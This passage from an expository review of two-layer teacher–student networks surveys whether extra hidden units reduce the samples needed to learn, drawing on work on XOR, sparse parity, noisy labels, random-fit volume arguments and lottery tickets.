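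They could not prove that every spurious minimum meets the condition, so they tested it. For each teacher width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from ordinary random weights and 100 times from very large ones. Every minimum they reached met the condition. At each minimum, every unit's K_j also had a negative eigenvalue, so splitting any unit would have created a direction in which the loss decreases.

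The theorem covers minima inherited from the smaller student but does not rule out new ones in the larger student. One extra unit is not always enough to avoid failure, since 20 units learning 19 still fail 49.1% of the time. The analysis uses the population loss throughout, so it does not show how many samples either network needs.

### Extra units as extra guesses

On some tasks, the benefit of width comes from the random initialisation. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, prove this for XOR, where a network must output 1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their network has p ReLU units that add to the output and p that subtract from it, and two of each are enough to compute XOR.

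A minimal network fails at least three times out of four. One adding unit has to respond to (1, 1) and another to (−1, −1). A random weight vector responds to exactly one of these two inputs, so both adding units respond to the same one with probability ½. The same holds for the subtracting units. The chance that all four inputs have a unit at the start is therefore ¼, and if an input has none, gradient descent never learns it. With p units of each kind, the chance that some input has none is

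$$1-\bigl(1-2^{\,1-p}\bigr)^2,$$

which is 0.75 for p = 2, about 0.23 for p = 4 and about 0.004 for p = 10. For p above 16, Brutzkus and Globerson prove that training succeeds with probability of at least about 99.7%.

XOR has only four inputs, all of them in the training set, so it cannot test generalisation. To test it, Brutzkus and Globerson use inputs made of many pairs of ±1 values. The label is positive if any pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Their network applies each unit to every pair and keeps the largest response (max-pooling). Test error fell as the number of units grew, even among runs that reached zero training error.

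A narrow network can generalise poorly because its training data may lack the inputs that would reveal a missing detector. If each input has 20 pairs with random values, about 98.7% of positive inputs contain all four possible patterns. A narrow network that detects only (1, 1) labels nearly all of these correctly and may fit the whole training set, but it fails on an input in which (−1, −1) is the only positive pattern. A wider network usually has detectors for both positive patterns from the start. During training its weight vectors gather around a few directions, so the extra units do not make the learned function more complicated.

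Capacity cannot explain this result in either direction. Because only four patterns exist, no network of this form, however wide, can label more than 15 inputs in every possible way. Width instead changes which solution gradient descent finds among those with zero training error. In phase retrieval, by contrast, a minimal student fails because it cannot reach zero training error.

### Sparse parity

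In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) directly measured how the number of samples needed changes with network width. Each input in their task is a list of d values of ±1, and its label is the product of k of them, which the learner has to identify. Knowing any k − 1 of the relevant values gives no information about the label, so partly correct guesses help the learner little.

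For d = 100 and k = 4, there are about 3.9 million possible sets of k inputs, and each label provides one bit, so about 22 labels could in principle identify the right set. But gradient descent on a narrow network needs on the order of dᵏ samples. Unlike in phase retrieval, the gap between these two sample sizes grows with d, so width has far more room to help.

Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 two-layer ReLU networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden units on training sets of 100 to 1,000,000 samples. They kept the other settings fixed and recorded how often training succeeded. In the main comparison, they ran 50 trials for each combination of width and sample size. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer samples and in fewer steps. These networks learned the parity perfectly from far fewer than dᵏ samples. Adding samples sometimes hurt at small widths, but adding units never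 did.

They also proved a trade-off for networks in which every unit starts with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For even k and s above a certain constant, gradient descent with weight decay succeeds with

$$m\propto\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^{k},\qquad n\propto\left(\frac{s}{k}\right)^{k-1}d^2\log d .$$

With k = 4, halving s multiplies the number of units by 16 and divides the number of samples by 8. If s is proportional to d, a constant number of units is enough, but the sample size grows like dᵏ⁺¹ log d. If s is constant, the sample size grows like d² log d, but the number of units grows like dᵏ.

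The formula for m comes from the chance that a unit's s initial weights include all k relevant positions. That chance is about (s/d)ᵏ, so roughly (d/s)ᵏ units are needed to get one that includes them all. Training then only has to separate the k relevant positions from that unit's s − k others, which takes far fewer samples than searching all d. Edelman and colleagues describe the network as a parallel search over many small subnetworks. In the experiments, networks with ordinary dense random weights showed a similar trade-off, although the theorem does not cover them.

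This search works only if the hidden weights can move. When a network's width and weight scaling keep its hidden weights nearly fixed during training, it behaves like a linear model on fixed features and needs at least on the order of dᵏ samples, regardless of its width.

Edelman and colleagues trained networks on 16 tabular classification datasets, each cut down to various sizes, and found that extra width nearly always reduced test error. On some datasets, their networks beat tuned random forests, a standard method for such data. This is weaker support than experiments with a known teacher provide, because the width of a minimal network for these tasks is unknown.

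### Noisy labels and one-pass training

The experiments described so far used exact labels. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, add random noise of variance σ² to the teacher's labels and use each sample once. They study committees, which are networks that add up the outputs of their hidden units, with sigmoid (which levels off at both ends), ReLU and linear units. A small set of overlaps between units determines the course of learning, as in one-pass training of quadratic networks.

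Without noise, a student with at least m* units eventually reaches zero error. With noise, the error settles at a positive value, which for sigmoid units and a small learning rate η is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\left(m-m^*+\frac{m^*}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

Surplus units raise the final error because they have nothing to learn and only fit noise. With a four-unit teacher, an eight-unit student ends with about 2.7 times the error of a minimal one. A learning rate 2.7 times smaller would remove the difference, but training would then take roughly 2.7 times as many steps, each with a new sample. Extra width therefore increases the number of samples needed in this setting. In ReLU and linear committees, the final error grew with width in the same way, and weight decay did not help.

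The result changes when the student also learns its output weights. Several sigmoid units then copy the same teacher unit, and their output weights add up to that unit's weight. Each copy makes different errors, so summing them averages out part of the noise. For a one-unit teacher, the final error falls in proportion to 1/m. With ReLU and linear units, the error stays about the same at every width. Goldt and colleagues suggest that this is because these units do not each settle on one teacher unit, which leaves no separate copies to average.

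They also tested committees with fixed output weights on a fixed training set, reused throughout training. The input dimension was 784 and the teacher had four units, and so 3,136 weights. With 50 samples per dimension, the minimal student had the lowest error. With 4 samples per dimension, which is one per teacher weight, sigmoid and ReLU students with more than four units did best. Among linear students, one unit was best at both training set sizes.

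As in quadratic networks, extra width helps when samples are scarce and the search is hard. When data are plentiful, noise is probably the main source of error, and surplus units do more harm than good. The experiment used one small noise level and measured errors at given sample sizes, so it does not locate a threshold for either width.

### Slower convergence near the teacher

For a minimal ReLU student, the loss curves upwards in every direction around each solution, so gradient descent converges exponentially fast once it is close to one. Safran and colleagues prove that adding even one unit makes the loss non-convex near a typical solution.

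A two-unit student reproduces a one-unit teacher if each student unit has half the teacher's weight vector. If the two units then move a small distance ε in opposite directions, perpendicular to the teacher's weight vector, the student's output changes only for inputs that switch one unit on and leave the other off. The share of such inputs and the error on each are both proportional to ε, so the mean squared error is about 0.85ε³. The gradient that pulls the units back together is then proportional to ε², so ε shrinks like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³, where t is training time.

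Sigmoid units are smooth, so shifting two copies of a teacher unit by ε in opposite directions changes the output in proportion to ε² and the loss in proportion to ε⁴. The loss should then fall like 1/t², as it does for quadratic students with surplus units. One-pass training of committees with more units than the teacher appears to approach perfect learning by a power law. The calculation above assumes that every student unit copies a teacher unit, which happens if the outputs are suitably rescaled and m is a multiple of m*. Goldt and colleagues instead describe an exponential approach, but for a solution in which the surplus weights shrink to zero.

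### When hidden units specialise

A student with several hidden units often learns in two stages. At first, all its units overlap equally with all the teacher's units, and the error stays on a plateau. Later, each unit specialises by aligning with a particular teacher unit, and the error drops sharply.

Barbier, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, use the replica method to calculate how much data specialisation requires. Their theory allows general activations and covers networks with many hidden units but far more input dimensions. Specialisation occurs once the number of samples exceeds a constant times the number of weights, m*d (20,000 for a teacher with 20 hidden units and 1,000 inputs). With too few samples, there is also a state in which the student memorises its training data without aligning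 with the teacher.

Barbier and colleagues tested the theory with noisy full-batch training, starting some runs from random weights and others near the teacher. In every range of sample sizes, runs from at least one kind of start matched a solution of their equations. The equations can have several solutions at once, so training from random weights may reach a worse one than the best the data permit. Ordinary gradient descent came close to the predicted error when it had enough data. All their student networks are as wide as the teacher, and whether extra units would make specialisation possible with fewer samples has yet to be calculated.

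### Guarantees for moderately wide students

Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, prove that a ReLU student can recover its teacher if its width exceeds a threshold that depends only on the teacher. This threshold can be large, since it grows exponentially with the dimension of the space that the teacher's weight vectors span, but it does not depend on the input dimension or the target error.

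Their training method first takes one large gradient step, which moves the student's weight vectors into the space spanned by the teacher's. A convex fit then adjusts the size of each unit's contribution. Finally, gradient descent trains both layers while weight decay is repeatedly halved, until each student unit either points along a teacher unit or vanishes. The extra width is needed only to ensure that every teacher unit starts with a student unit close to it, as in XOR. In the final stage, m* units are enough.

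Zhou and Ge analyse the population loss and note that a polynomial number of samples would also suffice. Akiyama and Suzuki (2021), in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, analyse a finite training set directly. They add a penalty proportional to the sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖, where w_j and a_j are unit j's input and output weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights by a positive factor and dividing its output weight by the same factor leaves its output unchanged, so weight decay on both layers has the same effect as this penalty.

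Their proof describes a student by the total output weight it gives to each direction. The loss is convex in this description, as a quadratic student's loss is in A, but there are infinitely many directions, so no matrix of fixed size can replace the description. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the teacher's units are perpendicular, the best penalised solution has exactly m* directions, which approach the teacher's as the penalty shrinks. The number of samples required is polynomial in d and m* and does not depend on the student's width.

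That independence means a sufficiently wide student can learn the teacher without needing more data for each unit it adds. But neither guarantee gives the number of samples a minimal student would need, so neither proves that a wider student needs fewer.

The table sets out what each study compared.

| Activation and task | Training method | Widths compared | Did extra width lower the sample count? | Source |
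|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 60-unit teacher | stochastic gradient descent | 60 to 480 units | not measured; wider students trained faster | Livni and colleagues |
| ReLU, teachers of up to 20 units | gradient descent, unlimited data | m* to 20 units | not measured; two extra units removed the observed traps | Safran and Shamir |
| ReLU, sparse parity | stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set | 10 to 100,000 units | yes | Edelman and colleagues |
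| ReLU with max-pooling, XOR patterns | gradient descent on a fixed training set | minimal and wider | not measured; test error fell at a given sample size | Brutzkus and Globerson |
| Sigmoid, first layer trained, noisy labels | one-pass | m* units and more | no; it rises for a given final error | Goldt and colleagues |
| Sigmoid, both layers trained, noisy labels | one-pass | m* units and more | not measured; final error fell with width | Goldt and colleagues |
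| Sigmoid and ReLU, four-unit teacher, noisy labels | repeated passes over a fixed training set | minimal and wider | not measured; wider was better at 4 samples per dimension and worse at 50 | Goldt and colleagues |
| General activations, narrow networks | full-batch, with and without noise | m* units only | not compared | Barbier and colleagues |
| ReLU, small teacher | three stages with decreasing weight decay | wide students only | not compared | Zhou and Ge |
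| ReLU, perpendicular teacher units | gradient descent with a sparsity penalty | wide students only | not compared; the sufficient number does not grow with width | Akiyama and Suzuki |

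## What the results say about why overparametrised networks generalise

In phase retrieval, extra width saves samples because it makes the search easier. Large networks may also generalise for other reasons. Say that a student fits if its training loss reaches zero, and that it generalises if it has learned the teacher's function. With noiseless labels, a student that generalises also fits, so its chance of success is a product:

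$$P(\text{generalises})=P(\text{fits})\times P(\text{generalises}\mid\text{fits}).$$

Now replace training with pure chance. A learner draws weights at random, from the distribution that training would start from, until a draw happens to fit the data. Call the result a random fit, and let R be the probability that it generalises. Wide networks could then succeed for three reasons:

- Optimisation: extra width raises P(fits), because training gets stuck less often.
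- Selection: training prefers solutions that generalise, so P(generalises | fits) is larger than R. This preference is the implicit bias, which *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes as widely believed to be a key factor in generalisation.
- Volume: R is already close to 1, so almost any method that fits the data will generalise.

Selection and volume can both contribute to generalisation. If R is 0.6 and trained students that fit generalise 95% of the time, the architecture accounts for most of the success and training adds the rest. But for wider networks to generalise from fewer samples, at least one of these probabilities has to rise with the number of hidden units.

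### What the quadratic network decides

With a one-unit teacher and clean labels, the quadratic network shows where each student fails:

| Samples per dimension | Minimal student | Student with m ≥ d |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | many functions fit | many functions fit |
| 1 to 2 | only the teacher's function fits, but training usually gets stuck | training always fits, but wrong functions also fit |
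| 2 to 3 | as above | training always fits; theory disagrees on whether wrong functions still fit |
| 3 to 7 | only the teacher's function fits, but training often gets stuck | training always fits, probably only with the teacher's function |
| above 7 | training usually succeeds at moderate d | training succeeds |

Between about 3 and 7 samples per dimension, P(generalises | fits) is 1 for both students, whatever method finds the fit. Training therefore can't improve generalisation by favouring some fits over others, and the wide student's whole advantage is that it is easier to optimise. If fits were chosen at random, the minimal student would need fewer samples, because it is certain to match the teacher once it fits d + 1 samples, while the wide student needs 2 to 3 times as many.

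With fewer samples, many functions fit the data, so it matters which one training finds. For wider teachers, vanishing weight decay can nearly halve the number of samples that a wide student needs, because it favours matrices with a small trace. With noisy labels, training also has to avoid fitting the noise.

### Why a random fit can generalise

The case for volume rests on redundancy, meaning that many different weight settings compute the same function. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove a version for clean labels and smooth activations. Let p be the number of weights and r the dimension of the set of weights that reproduce the teacher. A random fit then has exactly zero test error once

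$$n\ge p-r+1 .$$

Each sample imposes one equation on the weights, so after n samples the wrong fits form a set of dimension at most p − n. When p − n is smaller than r, the wrong fits have zero volume relative to the right ones, even if some still exist.

The quadratic network shows how much this depends on the architecture. A student with m units has md weights. To reproduce a one-unit teacher, every unit must be a multiple of w*, with multipliers whose squares average 1, so r = m − 1. The bound is therefore m(d − 1) + 2 samples, which at d = 100 is 101 for the minimal student, 200 for two units and 9,902 for 100 units. The last figure is far more than necessary, because the theorem does not use the fact that A has no negative eigenvalues.

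If the student also learns an output weight for every unit, it can switch off a surplus unit by setting that one weight to zero, and the unit's d input weights can then take any values. The bound falls to m + d, or 200 samples for a 100-unit student with 10,100 weights. Each extra unit adds one sample to the bound instead of 99. Yoshida and colleagues also give examples where extra width leaves the required number of samples unchanged or reduces it.

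*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar count for classifiers whose weights take only Q possible values. Let p̃ be the probability that random weights reproduce the teacher exactly. A learner that draws random networks until one fits the data then needs at most about 1/p̃ draws, and it could have made them all before seeing any data. A network with error ε fits all n samples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so once n is larger than about log(1/p̃)/ε, it is unlikely that any network drawn with that much error fits them all.

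In a two-layer network, m* of the student's m units have to copy the teacher, and the others only need an output weight of zero. This fixes about dm* + m weights, so log(1/p̃) is about (dm* + m) log Q. With input dimension d = 100, a one-unit teacher and Q = 4 possible values per weight, the bound for 10% error with 95% confidence is about 1,500 samples for a minimal student, 2,900 for a student with 100 units and 15,400 for one with 1,000 units. Counting all the weights of the 100-unit student would give about 140,000.

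This explains much of why large networks are not much worse than small ones. It does not explain why they would be better, since the bound rises with every added unit. The explanation also requires that a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs. For ResNet50, a standard network with 25% error, the teacher could have only 5% of the channels (groups of units) in each layer, or about 159,000 weights. Nobody knows whether such a small network exists.

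*Deep lifts* includes extensions to continuous weights in ReLU networks of any depth and to corrupted labels. With clean labels, the error bound is proportional to the product of the teacher's and the student's widths and depths, divided by n. If an adversary corrupts a fixed share ρ of the labels and the random fit must reproduce them all, the bound becomes roughly mρ for a student with m units per layer, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 1% of labels corrupted, the bound is therefore uninformative for a student with 100 or more units per layer. A random fit to noisy labels can still generalise, but the guarantee weakens as the student gets wider.

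### When every fit generalises

Emschwiller, Gamarnik and colleagues (2020) prove in *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression* that, given enough samples, every student that fits the teacher's labels generalises, however many units either network has. This is a stronger result than a high value of R.

The results show that a polynomial whose degree M depends on the target error and the depth, but not on the width, approximates both networks well. A polynomial in d inputs has on the order of dᴹ coefficients, so about that many samples determine it, and any two networks that agree on the samples must nearly agree everywhere. The quadratic network's output is exactly a polynomial of degree two, which is why d(d + 1)/2 samples always suffice for it.

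For other activations, the theorem requires many samples. With one hidden layer and a target error of ε, the exponent M is of order log(1/ε) for sigmoid units and 1/√ε for ReLU units. At d = 100, an exponent of 4 means 100 million samples. The theorem therefore applies to far larger samples than the few per dimension at which wide and minimal students differ.

The result of Emschwiller and colleagues also covers only some students. Each hidden unit's weights must have length 1, and the absolute values of the output weights must add up to at most a constant. The limit on the output weights excludes students that fit the data by cancelling large positive and negative contributions. Emschwiller and colleagues nevertheless argue that their result makes small-norm explanations unnecessary, since it holds even if the hidden weights are forced to be large in total. They can remove the limit on the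 output weights for networks with one hidden layer and non-negative output weights, but the result then requires a number of samples exponential in d.

To see whether polynomials are competitive in practice, they fitted polynomials of degree at most two to MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They used only products of nearby pixels because a full polynomial of degree two in MNIST's 784 pixels has about 308,000 coefficients. The accuracy was about 3% below that of typical convolutional networks, so much of what these networks learn on simple images may be a function of low complexity.

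### Experiments without gradient descent

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) found minima that generalise poorly close to every point along the path of stochastic gradient descent. Yet 11 gradient methods and 2 gradient-free methods all trained an image classifier that generalised well, which suggested that gradients were not why it generalised.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this with a procedure they call guess and check. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified all its training images correctly. The network was LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and the task was to tell two classes of image apart after training on 2 to 32 examples. These random fits were about as accurate as trained networks, and they improved as the network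 got wider, even though the same network can also fit its training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Chiang and colleagues concluded that solutions that generalise occupy most of the volume of weight space that fits the training images, and named this the volume hypothesis.

Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that classifies everything correctly is enough to lower its loss, so Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights and compared only networks with similar normalised loss. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that without this matching trained networks would do much better, because most random fits have a higher loss.

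Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trace much of the agreement to unsuitable initial weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are much larger than usual and produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradient then vanishes, and training stops with the decision boundary still close to the training images. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for random fits. With standard initial weights, the trained networks' average rose to 96.3%. The accuracy of random fits stayed the same, because scaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications. Training also improved almost every network that started from a random fit.

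They then varied the width of LeNet and two other architectures on up to 32 training images. Wider networks were more accurate after training. But across nearly all widths, random fits were about equally accurate, and random weights were about equally likely to fit the data. The earlier finding that random fits improve with width depends on how one normalises the loss. When Peleg and Hein divided the output by an estimate of how fast it can change with the input, accuracy fell with width among networks with similar normalised loss.

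Nearly every training run reached zero training error, so optimisation in the sense used above cannot explain the benefit of width here. The benefit comes from which zero-error solution training selects. Wider trained networks also left a larger margin between the decision boundary and the training images. The narrowest network generalised well with 400 training images, so suitable weights existed, but training did not find them with few images. Extra width therefore reduced the number of training images needed, as it did in phase retrieval, but for a different reason. Even the narrowest network could fit any labels on these training sets, so the experiment has no counterpart to a minimal student.

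Depth had a different effect. As Peleg and Hein added layers, random fits became less accurate, and the accuracy of trained networks either stagnated or fell. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture because both kinds of network changed in much the same way. They claim only that depth was harmful with so few images, not that it is harmful in general.

### Where random fits provably fail

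The clearest counterexample to the volume hypothesis comes from matrix sensing, which includes learning a quadratic network as a special case. Matrix factorisation writes the unknown matrix as a product of the student's weight matrices. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that as such a network gets wider, random weights that fit the training data generalise worse, until they do no better than random weights chosen without using the data.

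Random fits get worse as width grows because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Knowing some combinations of these entries reveals nothing about the others, so the training data cannot help predict unmeasured entries. Gradient descent from small initial weights avoids this problem because it builds up low-rank matrices first. In experiments with a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one and 15 measurements, gradient descent recovered the matrix well at every width with linear and tanh activations, while random fits got worse as width grew.

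This seems to conflict with the result of Yoshida and colleagues, but the two papers take limits in different orders. Yoshida and colleagues consider exact fits at a fixed width, where sets of lower dimension have no volume. Alexander and colleagues fix a tolerance for the training loss and then let the width grow. They note that, at any given width, a small enough tolerance might make random fits generalise. In practice the tolerance is never zero, so a favourable dimension count does not guarantee that random fits generalise.

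They find the reverse for depth. Random fits of a rank-one matrix become almost perfect as the network gets deeper, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, however, depth made random fits worse. Depth probably helps only when the target is simple in the way that deep random networks tend to be.

The number of samples also matters. Guess and check only works on tiny training sets, because a random function labels 32 images correctly with probability one in 4.3 billion. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got around this by estimating how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The method takes a random walk through the weights, flipping a few at a time and favouring combinations it has rarely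 visited. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination, and the walk continues until it visits all of them about equally often. The estimates then give the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training set.

With 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the advantage of trained networks over random fits generally shrank as the training set grew. This would explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage with at most 32 images, while other researchers who estimated volumes with larger training sets found that typical fits did about as well as trained networks. But in one of those researchers' examples, typical fits no longer did well once the network was wide enough. So volume may explain more of generalisation as the training set grows, but there is little sign that it explains more as the network gets wider.

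### Does width help only gradient descent?

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues speculated that width mainly helps gradient-based methods, and the experiments on random fits are mostly consistent with this. Width did not change how well random fits generalised on images, and it made them generalise worse in matrix factorisation.

However, extra width also helps some methods that do not follow gradients. In McRae's phase-retrieval experiments, extra units helped a trust-region method. PhaseLift, which enlarges the problem in the same way as a student with m ≥ d, does not need gradient descent either. More accurately, width helps any method that improves one candidate solution step by step and can get stuck. Message passing avoids getting stuck by other means, and a random draw cannot get stuck.

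Nearly all practical networks are trained by gradient methods, so restricting the result to those methods does little to weaken width as an explanation of their success. But Peleg and Hein ask whether the trend towards larger architectures is only an artefact of the optimiser, since good weights existed for their narrowest network and training did not find them. If so, a better training method could let smaller networks learn from fewer samples.

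### Lottery tickets

Pruning experiments seem to show that the extra weights are unnecessary. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their original random values and trained again. Subnetworks with no more than 10–20% of the weights matched the full network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The same subnetworks did worse when trained from new random weights. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network contains a small subnetwork whose initial weights happen to let it train well, and that larger networks train well because they contain more such subnetworks.

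Later work weakened the case that the original weights matter. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that with the larger learning rates common in practice, fresh random weights did as well as the original ones. For deeper networks, Frankle and colleagues had to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. By then the full network had already seen some data, so the ticket's success no longer depended only on lucky initial weights. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured, and Eran Malach and colleagues proved in 2020, that pruning can turn a large enough random network into a good one without training its weights.

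The lottery ticket hypothesis resembles what happens in the XOR and sparse-parity tasks, where extra units act as extra guesses. But we can infer little from it about sample counts, because finding the ticket requires first training the large network on the full training set. A ticket also differs from a minimal network because, as Buzaglo and colleagues point out, it has few weights, whereas a narrow teacher has few units.

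In phase retrieval, a trained wide student can be reduced even further, to a single unit. Once it has matched a one-unit teacher, every unit's weight vector is a multiple of w*, so one unit with rescaled weights can replace them all. It is less clear whether that unit could have learned the teacher alone. Among 100 random units at d = 100, the best one typically starts with an overlap of about 0.27 with the teacher, compared with 0.08 for an average unit. However, the proof that wide students avoid traps relies on spare units giving gradient descent a way to lower the loss, not on one unit's lucky start. Resetting the best unit to its initial weights and training it alone on the same samples would show whether the other units did more than raise the chance of a good start.

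### From the teacher–student model to practical networks

These results are hard to transfer to practical tasks mainly because those tasks have no known teacher. Nobody knows how many units a minimal network for recognising photographs would have, or whether a network of practical size could match the true labels at all. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. Comparisons on real data therefore use a wide network and a narrower one, without knowing whether the narrower one is minimal or can match the true labels.

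The optimisation benefit in phase retrieval depends on the student having trouble fitting its training set. At 7 samples per dimension, the minimal student has one weight for every seven labels, whereas practical networks often have more weights than samples and can fit even random labels. When a network already fits its training set from nearly every start, removing traps cannot improve the fit, so any gain from more width has to come from selection or volume. The phase-retrieval result therefore applies most directly to networks that are barely large enough for their task, which is also where engineers tend to notice that training fails.

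A more basic limit on the inference is that zero training loss implies the right function only if the teacher generated every label. Real datasets contain mistakes and ambiguous cases, and the experiments with sigmoid networks showed that extra width can raise the error as well as lower it when labels are noisy. Some of the benefit may remain with a few wrong labels, but the thresholds will no longer be sharp.

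Assuming Gaussian inputs probably affects the numbers more than the mechanism. Even for phase retrieval, the message-passing threshold shifts when the inputs are orthogonal. Images are further from Gaussian because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and most of the variation lies in relatively few directions. The number of pixels is therefore a poor measure of the input dimension, and a figure such as 2 samples per dimension has no direct equivalent for images. This structure may make learning easier, and Buzaglo and colleagues cite it as a reason a narrow teacher is plausible for real data.

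The restriction to two layers is harder to judge. Deep ReLU networks lack the convexity and the limit on capacity that make wide quadratic networks tractable, and no comparable theorem gives the number of samples a deep student needs at different widths. The studies of random fits also find that depth can shift the relative contributions of architecture and training to generalisation in either direction, so an explanation that is right for two layers could misjudge those contributions in a network with fifty.
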